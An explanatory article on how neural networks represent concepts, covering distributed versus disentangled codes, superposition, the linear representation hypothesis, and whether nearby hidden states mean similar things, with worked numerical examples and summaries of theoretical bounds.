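# Distributed and disentangled representations in neural networks, and whether nearby hidden states mean similar things

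## What "distributed", "disentangled" and "nearby" mean

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list the previous layer produced. Researchers call the list at an inner layer a *hidden state*, and each number in it a *unit* or *neuron*. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until the outputs are good. Programmers don't choose what the units stand for, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the hidden states represent information.

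Two ideas about that scheme are old and widespread. The first is that a hidden state stores many concepts at once, each spread over many units but with its own direction, so that one can read or change a concept without affecting the others. A concept here is any property of the input that a hidden state may encode, such as the language of a sentence or the colour of an object; many papers call it a "feature". The second idea is that inputs whose hidden states are close together have similar meanings. A network can have either property without the other, even though the two ideas sound alike.

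### Hidden states, directions and distances

Hidden states in language models are long lists of numbers, one for each unit. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) uses eight models whose hidden states have between 3,072 and 5,120 units. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and produces a list of 4,096 numbers after each layer for every word or piece of a word in the text.

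Such a list can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, with one axis for each number, and 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space with 4,096 axes, all at right angles. The school formulas for length and angle still hold there. A *direction* in this space is a fixed weighting of the units. Multiplying each unit's value by its weight and adding the products gives how far the hidden state extends along that direction. A weighting with 1 for a single unit and 0 for all the others is that unit's own axis, so if every concept had its own unit, the concept directions would all be at right angles. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, notes that in practice concept directions tend neither to line up with single units nor to be exactly perpendicular to one another.

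There are two common ways to measure how near two states are. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each unit. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between them at the origin. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine similarity ignores length, so two states can point the same way and still be far apart. For example, (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a cosine similarity of 1 but a Euclidean distance of about 12.7.

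Hidden states in transformers, the design behind most current language models, are known to lie in a narrow cone, so almost any two of them have a high cosine similarity, whatever the words. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore subtract the average state before computing cosines. This correction is sensible, but it makes the similarity of two words depend on which other words are in the collection.

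### One unit per concept, or many

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the field the terms "local" and "distributed". In a *local* representation, each entity has its own unit. In a *distributed* representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many entities.

One advantage they claimed for distributed codes was automatic generalisation, which they illustrated with apes. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". The pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions. This would not happen if each animal had its own unit, because changing the connections from the chimpanzee unit would not affect those from the gorilla unit. If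 the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the connections change again, so that liking onions becomes associated with the units that distinguish chimpanzees rather than the units all apes share.

The idea that nearness carries meaning has its root in this work, which states that "similar patterns tend to have similar effects". It adds that a code in which neighbours overlap heavily is useful only if the right effect for an item is roughly the average of the right effects for its neighbours. It also shows that training can override the tendency. A small network mapped 20 three-letter strings to randomly drawn meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words. After long training, it produced the correct meaning 99.9% of the time.

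"Distributed" has two different meanings. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, separates them with an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Thorpe. In the example, units that are either on or off encode coloured shapes. There are four colours and four shapes, which makes sixteen possible objects.

- A local code uses sixteen units, one for each object.
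- A code by *composition* uses eight: four for the colours and four for the shapes. A green square switches on "green" and "square".
- A code by *superposition*, in its densest form, uses four. Four on/off units have sixteen patterns, and each object gets one of them. No unit means "green", and in general no weighted sum of units does either.

These codes differ in which objects they place close together. In the local code, a green square is as far from a green circle as from a red triangle. In the compositional code, the green square shares an active unit with the green circle, giving a cosine of 0.5, but shares none with the red triangle, giving a cosine of 0. In the dense code, switching one unit may turn a green square into a red triangle, because the patterns are unrelated to the objects' properties. The generalisation from chimpanzees to gorillas therefore comes from composition, while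 superposition saves units. Olah observes that people sometimes credit distributed codes with both benefits at once, although the two trade off against each other.

This follows from counting patterns. With *m* on/off units there are 2^*m* patterns. If *n* concepts can occur in any combination, the code needs 2^*n* patterns to keep the combinations apart, so *n* cannot be larger than *m*. If only one concept ever occurs at a time, the same units can represent 2^*m* concepts, though recovering them takes a non-linear step. Real inputs fall between these cases. Any one sentence involves few of the things a sentence could be about, so most combinations never arise, and a network can use the spare patterns to represent more concepts. Thorpe also described a mixed code of this sort, in which units A and B together mean green, D and E together mean square, and each unit also helps to encode something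 else. Hinton and colleagues had already found that their overlapping codes work only when few items are present at once.

Superposition now means storing more concepts than there are units, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, a definition that comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, one concept's presence looks like faint traces of several others, which the paper calls interference. The number of concepts that fit can grow exponentially with the number of units, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

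Olah also mentions a code that is distributed only because it has been rotated, and sets it aside as trivial. Rotating a code that has one unit per concept spreads every concept across all the units, but leaves all distances and angles unchanged. Whether it makes sense to study single units depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that many layers apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, which makes the unit axes special and may lead concepts to line up with them. The word vectors at a model's input don't go through such a function. One could apply any invertible linear transformation to them and undo it in the next set of weights, and the model would produce the same outputs with entirely different units.

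### What counts as disentangled

*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, set the goal that representations should not only be distributed but also disentangle the factors that produce the data, such as an object and its shadow. A disentangled code represents the object and the shadow separately, whereas a code made insensitive to shadows discards the information about the shadow.

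Researchers have disagreed ever since about what "apart" requires. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) finds no agreed definition. One much-cited definition requires a change in one number of the representation to correspond to a change in one factor, while another requires the reverse, that a change in one factor correspond to a change in one number. A rotated representation meets neither definition, although rotating the axes back would fix it.

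*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement that each factor have its own unit. Its example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally, move vertically and change colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which responds to one of these changes and is unaffected by the others. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The definition allows any rotation of the representation's axes. It also implies that 3D rotations of an object must share a single subspace, because turning the object about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order.

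For trained networks, the useful definition is that a code is disentangled to the extent that one can read or change each concept without disturbing the others. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) measures this using a subspace that supposedly holds one concept. *Purity* is a classifier's error when it guesses a different concept from that subspace alone. *Interference* is the classifier's error on that other concept after the subspace is removed. High purity and low interference indicate disentanglement. (Elhage and colleagues use "interference" for the noise between directions, which is related but not identical.) Two further measures cover how much of the original concept one can read inside the subspace and how much leaks outside it.

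Naowarat and colleagues applied the measures to BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. Two standard methods found different subspaces, and gender was as easy to read from each as from the whole hidden state. Removing the subspace found by ordinary logistic regression left much of the information about gender, while removing the other left almost none. A network can therefore hold a concept redundantly, so it may be unjustified to speak of "the" gender direction.

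Purity is harder to measure when concepts are correlated. In Almudévar and Ortega's example, a part of the representation that encodes only a banana's shape still makes yellow a good guess, because most bananas are yellow. Someone who measures purity with a classifier can therefore predict colour from the shape subspace, and may wrongly conclude that the network has entangled the two rather than that shape and colour are correlated in fruit.

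Research on disentanglement generally assumes that there are at most as many concepts as dimensions, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes, while work on superposition assumes there are more. With more concepts than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Disentanglement is then a matter of degree, because a plain weighted sum for one concept will also pick up some of the others.

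### The linear representation hypothesis

The modern form of the claim about directions is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Elhage and colleagues write a hidden state *h* as a weighted sum,

*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃ + …

where each *w* is the fixed direction of one concept and each *x* is how strongly that concept is present. The concepts themselves may be very complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from concepts to hidden state, has to be linear.

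How many concepts does this cover? Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two answers. On the weak form, networks represent "some or many" of their concepts as directions. On the strong form they represent all, or the vast majority, in this way. Smith regards the weak form as well supported and the strong one as speculative, and warns that a long list of successes for the weak form does little to establish the strong. (The labels are not quite stable. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses "weak" for a version in which concepts that vary together can form curved structures.)

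The strong form can be refuted, and counterexamples exist. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form is harder to refute because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) observes, its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying it was not one of the "some". This matters because many papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and many of these make that assumption.

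They propose that a claim should name the model, layer, concept and data, since each can change the answer, rather than address whether the hypothesis is true in general. "Gender" means the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and a biased guess about a nurse in another, so success with one is no evidence about the other. Results also vary with the data. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

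Lee and colleagues also want a claim to specify whether the concept is only *readable* or also *used*. A concept is linearly readable at a layer if some weights *W* and constant *b* exist for which the prediction *Wh* + *b* has an average error below a stated tolerance on the chosen data. Researchers find such weights by training a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression that predicts the concept from hidden states. Even a very accurate probe cannot establish that the network uses the concept. The network uses it if a suitable edit to the hidden state produces the matching change in the output.

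Olah's local code has one unit for each coloured shape and none for "red". A linear probe for red would still work perfectly, because it only has to add up the units for red circle, red square and so on. It seems wrong to conclude from this that the code has a concept of red. An analysis can also miss structure that is there. Smith imagines a network that encodes three colours and three shapes by composition, using six directions, and a researcher who analyses it with a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If the dictionary is too large, the autoencoder may find nine directions, one for each coloured shape, and the researcher won't see the composition.

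A simple sum of features cannot represent which features belong together, which Hinton and colleagues already knew as the *binding problem*. A red circle with a blue square produces the same code as a blue circle with a red square, because both activate "red", "blue", "circle" and "square". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a similar example with digits, where a plain sum of the concepts 2, 1 and 7 cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They propose that networks multiply every entry of a content vector by every entry of a position vector, then add up the results for all the items. As long as the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can then recover the item in each position. The hidden state is still a sum of directions, but each direction represents a pair such as "7 in third place", built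 from reusable parts. Whether this supports the linear hypothesis depends on whether such pairs count as concepts.

### What "similar meaning" can mean

The claim about nearness has an ambiguity of its own, in the words "similar meaning". They can mean at least three things.

Two inputs can be similar in at least three senses. People may judge them similar, as they would "sofa" and "couch". The inputs may share a property that depends on the world, such as truth. "Lisbon is in Portugal" and "Seven is a prime number" are both true, though hardly anyone would call them similar. Or they may have the same effect on the network's output. "The opposite of hot is" and "January in Moscow is usually very" both make "cold" a likely next word, but have little else in common.

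Hinton and colleagues were talking about effects, and we can expect nearby states to have similar effects to some extent. In ordinary networks, the later layers compute the output continuously from the hidden state, so two states that are close enough must lead to nearly the same output, though they may need to be very close. No comparable argument covers human judgement or properties of the world. Whether nearness tracks those depends on what the network learned, so it has to be measured.

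*Representational similarity analysis*, one of two measures that come up often, compares two tables of pairwise similarities for the same set of items. One table might hold the cosines between a network's hidden states, and the other might hold people's similarity ratings for the same pairs. The score is the correlation between the two tables, so the method can compare systems that have different numbers of units or, as with a network and a group of people, no units in common.

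*Nearest-neighbour overlap* uses only the closest items. It is the share of an item's *k* nearest neighbours according to one table that are also among its *k* nearest according to the other. Schiekiera and colleagues used both measures on 5,000 English nouns, with *k* ranging from 5 to 200.

### A worked example: language and truth

A network with two units can show that the claim about directions may hold even when the claim about nearness fails. Suppose one unit encodes a sentence's language, as +10 for English and −10 for French, and the other encodes its truth, as +1 for true and −1 for false. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both units encode both concepts.

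| Sentence | Language | Truth | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, true | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| English, false | 10 | −1 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| French, true | −10 | 1 | −7.8 | −6.4 |
| French, false | −10 | −1 | −6.4 | −7.8 |

The code is distributed, though only in the sense that Olah calls trivial. It is also perfectly disentangled. The sum of the two units, divided by √2, gives the language, and unit 2 minus unit 1, divided by √2, gives the truth value. Adding 1.4 to unit 1 and subtracting 1.4 from unit 2 turns a true sentence into a false one without changing the language. Even the strong form of the linear hypothesis holds for these two concepts.

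Each sentence in the table has the opposite truth value from its nearest neighbour. Rotation doesn't change angles or distances, so we can use the original coordinates to check this. The true English sentence is at (10, 1) and the false one is at (10, −1). Their cosine is (100 − 1) / 101, or 0.98, and they are 2 apart. The true English and true French sentences have a cosine of −0.98 and are 20 apart.

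Both similarity measures show this. The cosines have a correlation of 1.00 with a table that has 1 for pairs in the same language and 0 for the rest, and −0.49 with the equivalent table for truth. (The minus sign comes partly from the tiny sample, in which no two different sentences share both language and truth.) With *k* = 1, nearest-neighbour overlap is complete for language and zero for truth. A researcher with only these scores might conclude that the network does not encode truth, even though a linear probe would classify it without error.

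When concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared distance between two states is the sum of their squared differences along each concept. A difference of 20 in one concept adds 400 to this sum, while a difference of 2 in another adds only 4. Disentanglement constrains the directions but not how much states vary along them, so nearby states may still differ on a particular concept.

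The sizes are also partly arbitrary. If the next layer begins with a linear step, we can multiply the truth coordinate by 100 and have that layer divide it by 100 again, leaving the outputs unchanged for every input. But the true English and the true French sentence now have cosine 0.98, and neighbours share a truth value but differ in language. The choice of items matters as well. If we return to the original scale, keep only the English sentences and subtract their average as Schiekiera and colleagues do, the two hidden states become (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their cosine is now −1, although they were nearly identical when the collection included the French sentences.

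The reverse also happens. A model can arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, so that Monday is next to Sunday and Tuesday, but no single direction is enough to identify the day.

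## Theory: how many concepts fit into one hidden state

Language models probably need to represent far more concepts than they have units. With 4,096 units, there is room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions. There is room for vastly more if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, but two hidden states can then be identical even though they have no concept in common.

### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

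In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Suppose two vectors each have *d* entries, and each entry is +1/√*d* or −1/√*d* with equal probability, so both vectors have length 1. Their cosine is the sum of *d* products, each equally likely to be +1/*d* or −1/*d*. Most of these products cancel, so the sum is typically about √*d* × 1/*d*, or 1/√*d*, in size. That is 0.71 for *d* = 2 and 0.016 for *d* = 4,096, where the angle is about 89 degrees. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude for vectors drawn evenly from a sphere.

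Two random directions in a hidden state with *d* units rarely have a cosine far from zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the chance that the cosine is further than *μ* from zero is at most 2·exp(−*dμ*²/2). There are about *m*²/2 pairs among *m* directions, so if *m* is below exp(*dμ*²/4), there is a set of *m* directions in which every pair has a cosine within *μ* of zero. For 4,096 units and *μ* = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the units squares the number, to about 780 million. Keeping 4,096 units and allowing cosines up to 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷.

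Carefully arranging the concepts' directions hardly reduces average interference compared with choosing them at random. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) scale each readout so that its own concept registers as 1. They show that the squared interference between *m* concepts in *d* units, averaged over all pairs, is then at least (*m* − *d*)/(*d*(*m* − 1)). When there are many more concepts than units, this minimum is about 1/*d*, which random directions already achieve.

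### The toy model of superposition

Even if there is room for extra directions, training might not use it. Elhage and colleagues checked this with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input *x* is a list of concept strengths, so the researchers know the true concepts. The network computes

*h* = *Wx*, then output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*),

and training pushes the output to match *x*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants, one per concept. Each column of *W* is one concept's direction. The second step reads each concept as the weighted sum along its direction (the dot product). In the training data each concept is absent with a fixed probability, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

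Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the *d* most important concepts and dropping the rest. With it, the number of concepts the network stores depends on how often they are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two units on five concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts were always active, the network gave two of them perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each concept was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

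Storing two concepts in opposite directions causes little error because an active concept pushes the readout of its opposite below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The pentagon also has positive interference, which does cause errors.

### Working through the pentagon

The concepts are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon. Each direction has length 1, and neighbours are 72 degrees apart. The dot products, before the constants and the ReLU, are as follows.

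| Active concepts (strength 1) | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only concept 1 is active, subtracting 0.31 from every readout and applying the ReLU removes all the interference but lowers the correct readout to 0.69. The trained networks used a slightly negative constant and compensated for the lower readout with longer directions. When two neighbouring concepts are active together, subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves a readout of 1 for both and 0 for the rest.

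Concepts 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart, and concept 2 lies halfway between them. The sum of concepts 1 and 3 therefore points along concept 2, with length 0.62, and only concept 2 passes the threshold. A better decoder wouldn't help, because concept 2 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same hidden state.

So the state for "1 and 3" has a cosine of 1 with the state for "2", although they share no concept, and a cosine of only 0.31 with the state for "1", which it does share a concept with. Every hidden state in this example is still a sum of fixed concept directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. Superposition can therefore put states that share no concept closer together than states that share one, even when all the concepts vary equally in strength, unlike in the language-and-truth example.

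How much this matters depends on how often such pairs occur. If each concept is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 77% of inputs contain no concept, 20% contain one and about 2% contain two or more. Half of the possible pairs are neighbours, so only about 1% of inputs contain a damaging pair. A network that stored just two concepts would lose information whenever one of the other three was active, which is 14% of the time, so superposition is clearly better here. If each concept were active half the time, 81% of inputs would contain at least two, and the pentagon would be a poor code.

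Training can also arrange the directions so that the ones that interfere with each other belong to concepts unlikely to occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made some concepts always occur together, the networks tended to make their directions perpendicular, or to put them side by side if there wasn't enough room. Concepts that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

Two units are an extreme case, with overlaps far above 0.016, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model on 10,000 equally important concepts, with an average of 50 active per input. Narrow networks stored more concepts than they had units but still left some out, even though all the concepts were statistically identical. Wider networks stored more, until at a critical width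 every concept had a direction. In both theory and experiment, this width grew roughly as *k* log(*m*/*k*), where *m* is the number of concepts and *k* the average number active. The theory treats overlaps as random noise with a typical size close to 1/√*d*, and its predictions closely match the results from the trained networks. When some concepts were more common than others, the networks tended to store the common ones first.

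### Bounds that hold for every input

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng ask how many units a layer needs if errors are never acceptable, whereas a trained network can tolerate errors on rare inputs. In their setup, each of *m* concepts has a strength between −1 and 1, and at most *k* concepts are active at once. The hidden state is again a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which they call *representation vectors*. A separate *probe vector* reads each concept by a dot product, and every reading must be within *ε* of the true strength for every possible combination of strengths.

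They prove that *d* of order *k*² log *m* is enough, and that *d* of order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) is necessary when *m* is large enough relative to *k* and *ε*. The two bounds nearly match, so the number of units has to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active concepts, but only as fast as the logarithm of the total number of concepts.

The proof that this many units are enough gives each concept a random direction and uses that same vector to represent and read the concept. If every pair of directions has a cosine below *ε*/*k*, then *k* active concepts change a reading by at most *k* × *ε*/*k* = *ε*. Random cosines shrink as 1/√*d*, so reducing them to *ε*/*k* takes *d* of order (*k*/*ε*)². Controlling all the pairs at once adds the logarithmic factor.

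The number of units that the proof shows to be sufficient grows much faster with the number of active concepts than with the total number of concepts. With a million concepts and *ε* = 0.5, which is enough to tell a fully present concept from an absent one, about 3,500 units are sufficient for four active concepts and about 14,000 for eight. With a billion concepts and four active, about 5,300 units are sufficient.

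The other direction is harder because the probe vectors may differ from the representation vectors. The proof uses an *m* × *m* table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the response of probe *i* to concept *j*. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Since every response is computed from the same *d* units, the table has rank at most *d*, meaning at most *d* of its rows are linearly independent.

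1. By a theorem of Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If *d* is too small, every group of about *m*/(4*k*) concepts therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than *ε*/*k*.
2. Draw a graph with a line between every two concepts that interfere this much. No group of that size is free of lines, and Turán's theorem says that such a graph must have many lines overall.
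3. Some probe must then respond too strongly to at least 2*k* other concepts. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign.
4. An input that activates just those *k* concepts shifts the reading by more than *ε*, which contradicts the requirement.

A non-linear decoder can avoid the *k*² factor. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover mostly-zero lists from few measurements, show that *d* of order *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough for exact recovery. Of all the lists of concept strengths that would produce the observed hidden state, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total absolute strength. This takes much more computation than a dot product. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a constant and a ReLU to each linear readout isn't enough to get the benefit. This matters for networks because a unit in the next layer typically computes this kind of readout.

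Requiring the readout to handle every combination of concepts is also very strict. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of active concepts and then draws the directions at random. A linear readout then works with high probability if *d* is of order *k* log *m*, because the *k* random overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel. Their sum is typically about √(*k*/*d*), whereas in the worst case they all add up. For a million concepts, *ε* = 0.5 and no other noise, Vompa's formula allows 26 active concepts in 4,096 units with 99% probability, compared with four under the strict guarantee.

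This probably explains why the networks of Guo and colleagues needed only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) units despite their simple readout, since training reduced their average error and did not protect them against the worst combination. It is less clear which bound describes a language model. Concepts that occur together in text are not a random selection, so their overlaps may not cancel. Successive layers could also decode non-linearly, for instance by estimating some concepts, subtracting their contribution and reading what remains. Vompa notes that transformers can run such procedures, but it is unknown how much language models do so.

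### What the bounds leave open about geometry

Garg and colleagues show that the representation vectors of different concepts don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Each concept's probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' representation vectors, but the representation vectors themselves may all point in almost the same direction.

The construction starts with nearly perpendicular directions *c*₁, *c*₂, …, plus two spare directions *p* and *q*. Concept *i* gets the representation vector *c*ᵢ + 3*p* and the probe vector *c*ᵢ + 3*q* (the factor 3 is only an example). The spare directions are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else, so they hardly affect any probe's reading. But the representation vectors of two different concepts have a cosine of about 0.9, while a single concept's representation and probe vectors have a cosine of about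 0.1.

Any two inputs with one active concept each would also have hidden states with a cosine of about 0.9, even if the concepts were different. This resembles the narrow cone found in transformers. A high cosine between raw hidden states therefore need not mean that they share any concept a probe would read. The construction needs long vectors, because if all representation and probe vectors have lengths near 1 and *ε* is small, each concept's representation vector must nearly coincide with its probe vector, and the vectors of different concepts must be nearly perpendicular.

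### Near-perpendicular vectors as evidence

Researchers have also taken right angles between concept vectors in trained models as a sign of meaningful structure. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors that the language model Gemma-2B uses to score possible next words. They rescaled the space to try to make independent concepts perpendicular (the "causal inner product"), then estimated a vector for each category from its words. The vector for "animal" was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", as their theory of hierarchies predicts.

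In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) ran the same code on categories that should not behave this way, including a nonsense category containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots looked much the same, and joy was nearly perpendicular to sadness, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. In a longer follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024), random word vectors from an untrained model gave the same pattern. Gemma-2B has 2,048 units, so random vectors are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.022, and the rescaling pushes the word vectors further towards right angles.

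Averaging alone can produce right angles between nested categories and their members. If words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then the difference between any member and the category is exactly perpendicular to the category, whichever words it contains. For three words, the average has a squared length of 1/3 and a dot product of 1/3 with each word, so the difference has a dot product of 0 with the average.

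Park and colleagues added controls in a revised version. One replaced the parent category with a random one, and the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues object that this was bound to happen. Subtracting an unrelated vector from "mammal" gives a vector that points partly away from the unrelated one, with a cosine of about −0.7 if the two original vectors are equally long. In a second, more convincing control, Park and colleagues estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The right angle remained with the real word vectors but not with shuffled ones, where the cosine was around −0.2. Related categories such as "bird" and "mammal" also had clearly positive cosines, which fell to nearly zero after shuffling. These positive cosines are better evidence of learned structure than any right angle, because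 with 2,048 units chance almost never produces a cosine as high as 0.3.

Borobia and colleagues also question claims that training finds especially efficient arrangements. In their measurements, random directions came within 0.05% of the lowest possible average interference. They then examined 40 published sets of directions from trained models, most found by sparse autoencoders, and all 40 had more interference than random directions. Even with the best linear readout, they were between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum. When autoencoders were trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the excess was at most 0.65%, so most of the excess interference in the trained models seems to come from what they had learned.

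## Theory: when training produces separate directions

A network can have room for a separate direction for every concept and still not learn those directions. Several theories explain why training should produce them, at least in simplified networks. Other results show that neither the data nor the outputs fully determine the hidden states, so two networks that perform equally well can differ in which inputs they place close together.

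### Similarity from shared properties

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how hidden states develop in a *deep linear network*. The network computes a hidden state *h* = *W*₁*x* and an output *W*₂*h*, with no non-linear step in between. It can only compute linear functions, but its learning is non-linear because the two sets of weights are multiplied together. The input identifies an item and the output lists its properties. The theory assumes uncorrelated inputs, small random starting weights and slow gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error.

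In their example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into four patterns, each with a strength. The pattern common to all the items has strength 2.65, and the contrast between animals and plants has strength 1.73. The contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have strength 1.

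The network learns each pattern along its own direction in the hidden state, and these directions are perpendicular. The time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates canaries from salmon. The solution gives these cosines between hidden states:

| Stage of training | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak |
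|---|---|---|
| Only the two strongest patterns learned | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All four patterns learned | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Items therefore end up closer together when they share more of the properties that the network has to predict. If the outputs had been mostly about colour, the canary might have ended up next to a yellow rose.

Nearness reflects shared properties in this model partly because training starts with small weights. As in the language-and-truth example, transforming the hidden states can change the distances between them without changing the outputs, if *W*₂ undoes the transformation. Saxe and colleagues show that small starting weights keep this transformation close to a rotation, which preserves distances.

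### Why next-word prediction favours parallel differences

Language models have a non-linear output step and a different training goal. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models this case with concepts that are either on or off. It assumes that each combination of concepts corresponds to a different next word. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open, and only the fixed ones affect the next word's probabilities. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

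The model turns a context *x* into a hidden state *f*(*x*) at its last layer and has an output vector *g*(*y*) for each word *y*. It computes probabilities with the *softmax* formula,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / (the sum of the same expression over all words).

Training minimises *cross-entropy*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Under one further assumption, this makes the step from "king" to "queen" parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

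1. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the sum in the formula. Taking logarithms gives log[*p*(queen | *x*) / *p*(king | *x*)] = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(queen) − *g*(king)).
2. Assume that in every context that leaves gender open, the model gives the same log-odds *k* for every pair of words that differ only in gender. This is true if gender is independent of all the other concepts and the model has learned the probabilities correctly.
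3. Then *f*(*x*)·(*g*(queen) − *g*(king)) = *k* = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(woman) − *g*(man)), so the difference between the two steps has a dot product of 0 with *f*(*x*).
4. Since this holds for all these contexts, the two steps can differ only in a part that is perpendicular to every one of their hidden states. Once we remove that part, the steps are identical.

The assumption in step 2 is very strong. In real text, the odds of a female word depend heavily on whether the topic is nursing or the papacy. Jiang and colleagues call the assumption stringent and give a second argument that doesn't need it.

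A context that settles gender should give words of the wrong gender a probability near zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the output vectors of right-gender and wrong-gender words further apart. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training by fixing two context vectors, one for each gender, and training only the differences between the output vectors. Every training step adds a mixture of the same two context vectors to each difference. These additions eventually outweigh the random starting values, and the cosine between any two of these differences tends to 1. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the differences between context vectors line up with the differences between output vectors.

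Neither version covers training on all kinds of context at once. In an example with three concepts, a network trained only on contexts about the first two learned a direction for the second concept that changed with the value of the first. Separating these two concepts took a wider range of contexts.

Simulations suggest that the conclusion can hold even when the assumption in step 2 fails. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on three to seven concepts with randomly chosen dependencies, which generally violated that assumption. The differences for a given concept still had average cosines between 0.97 and 0.997. In the language model LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences matched the French-Spanish difference between words better than it matched the differences for unrelated word concepts, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

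### What the training loss leaves open

The training loss doesn't determine angles or distances, even where it makes differences parallel. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows this with the softmax formula. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix *A*, and every last-layer hidden state by the inverse transpose of *A*, leaves the dot products between hidden states and output vectors unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same too.

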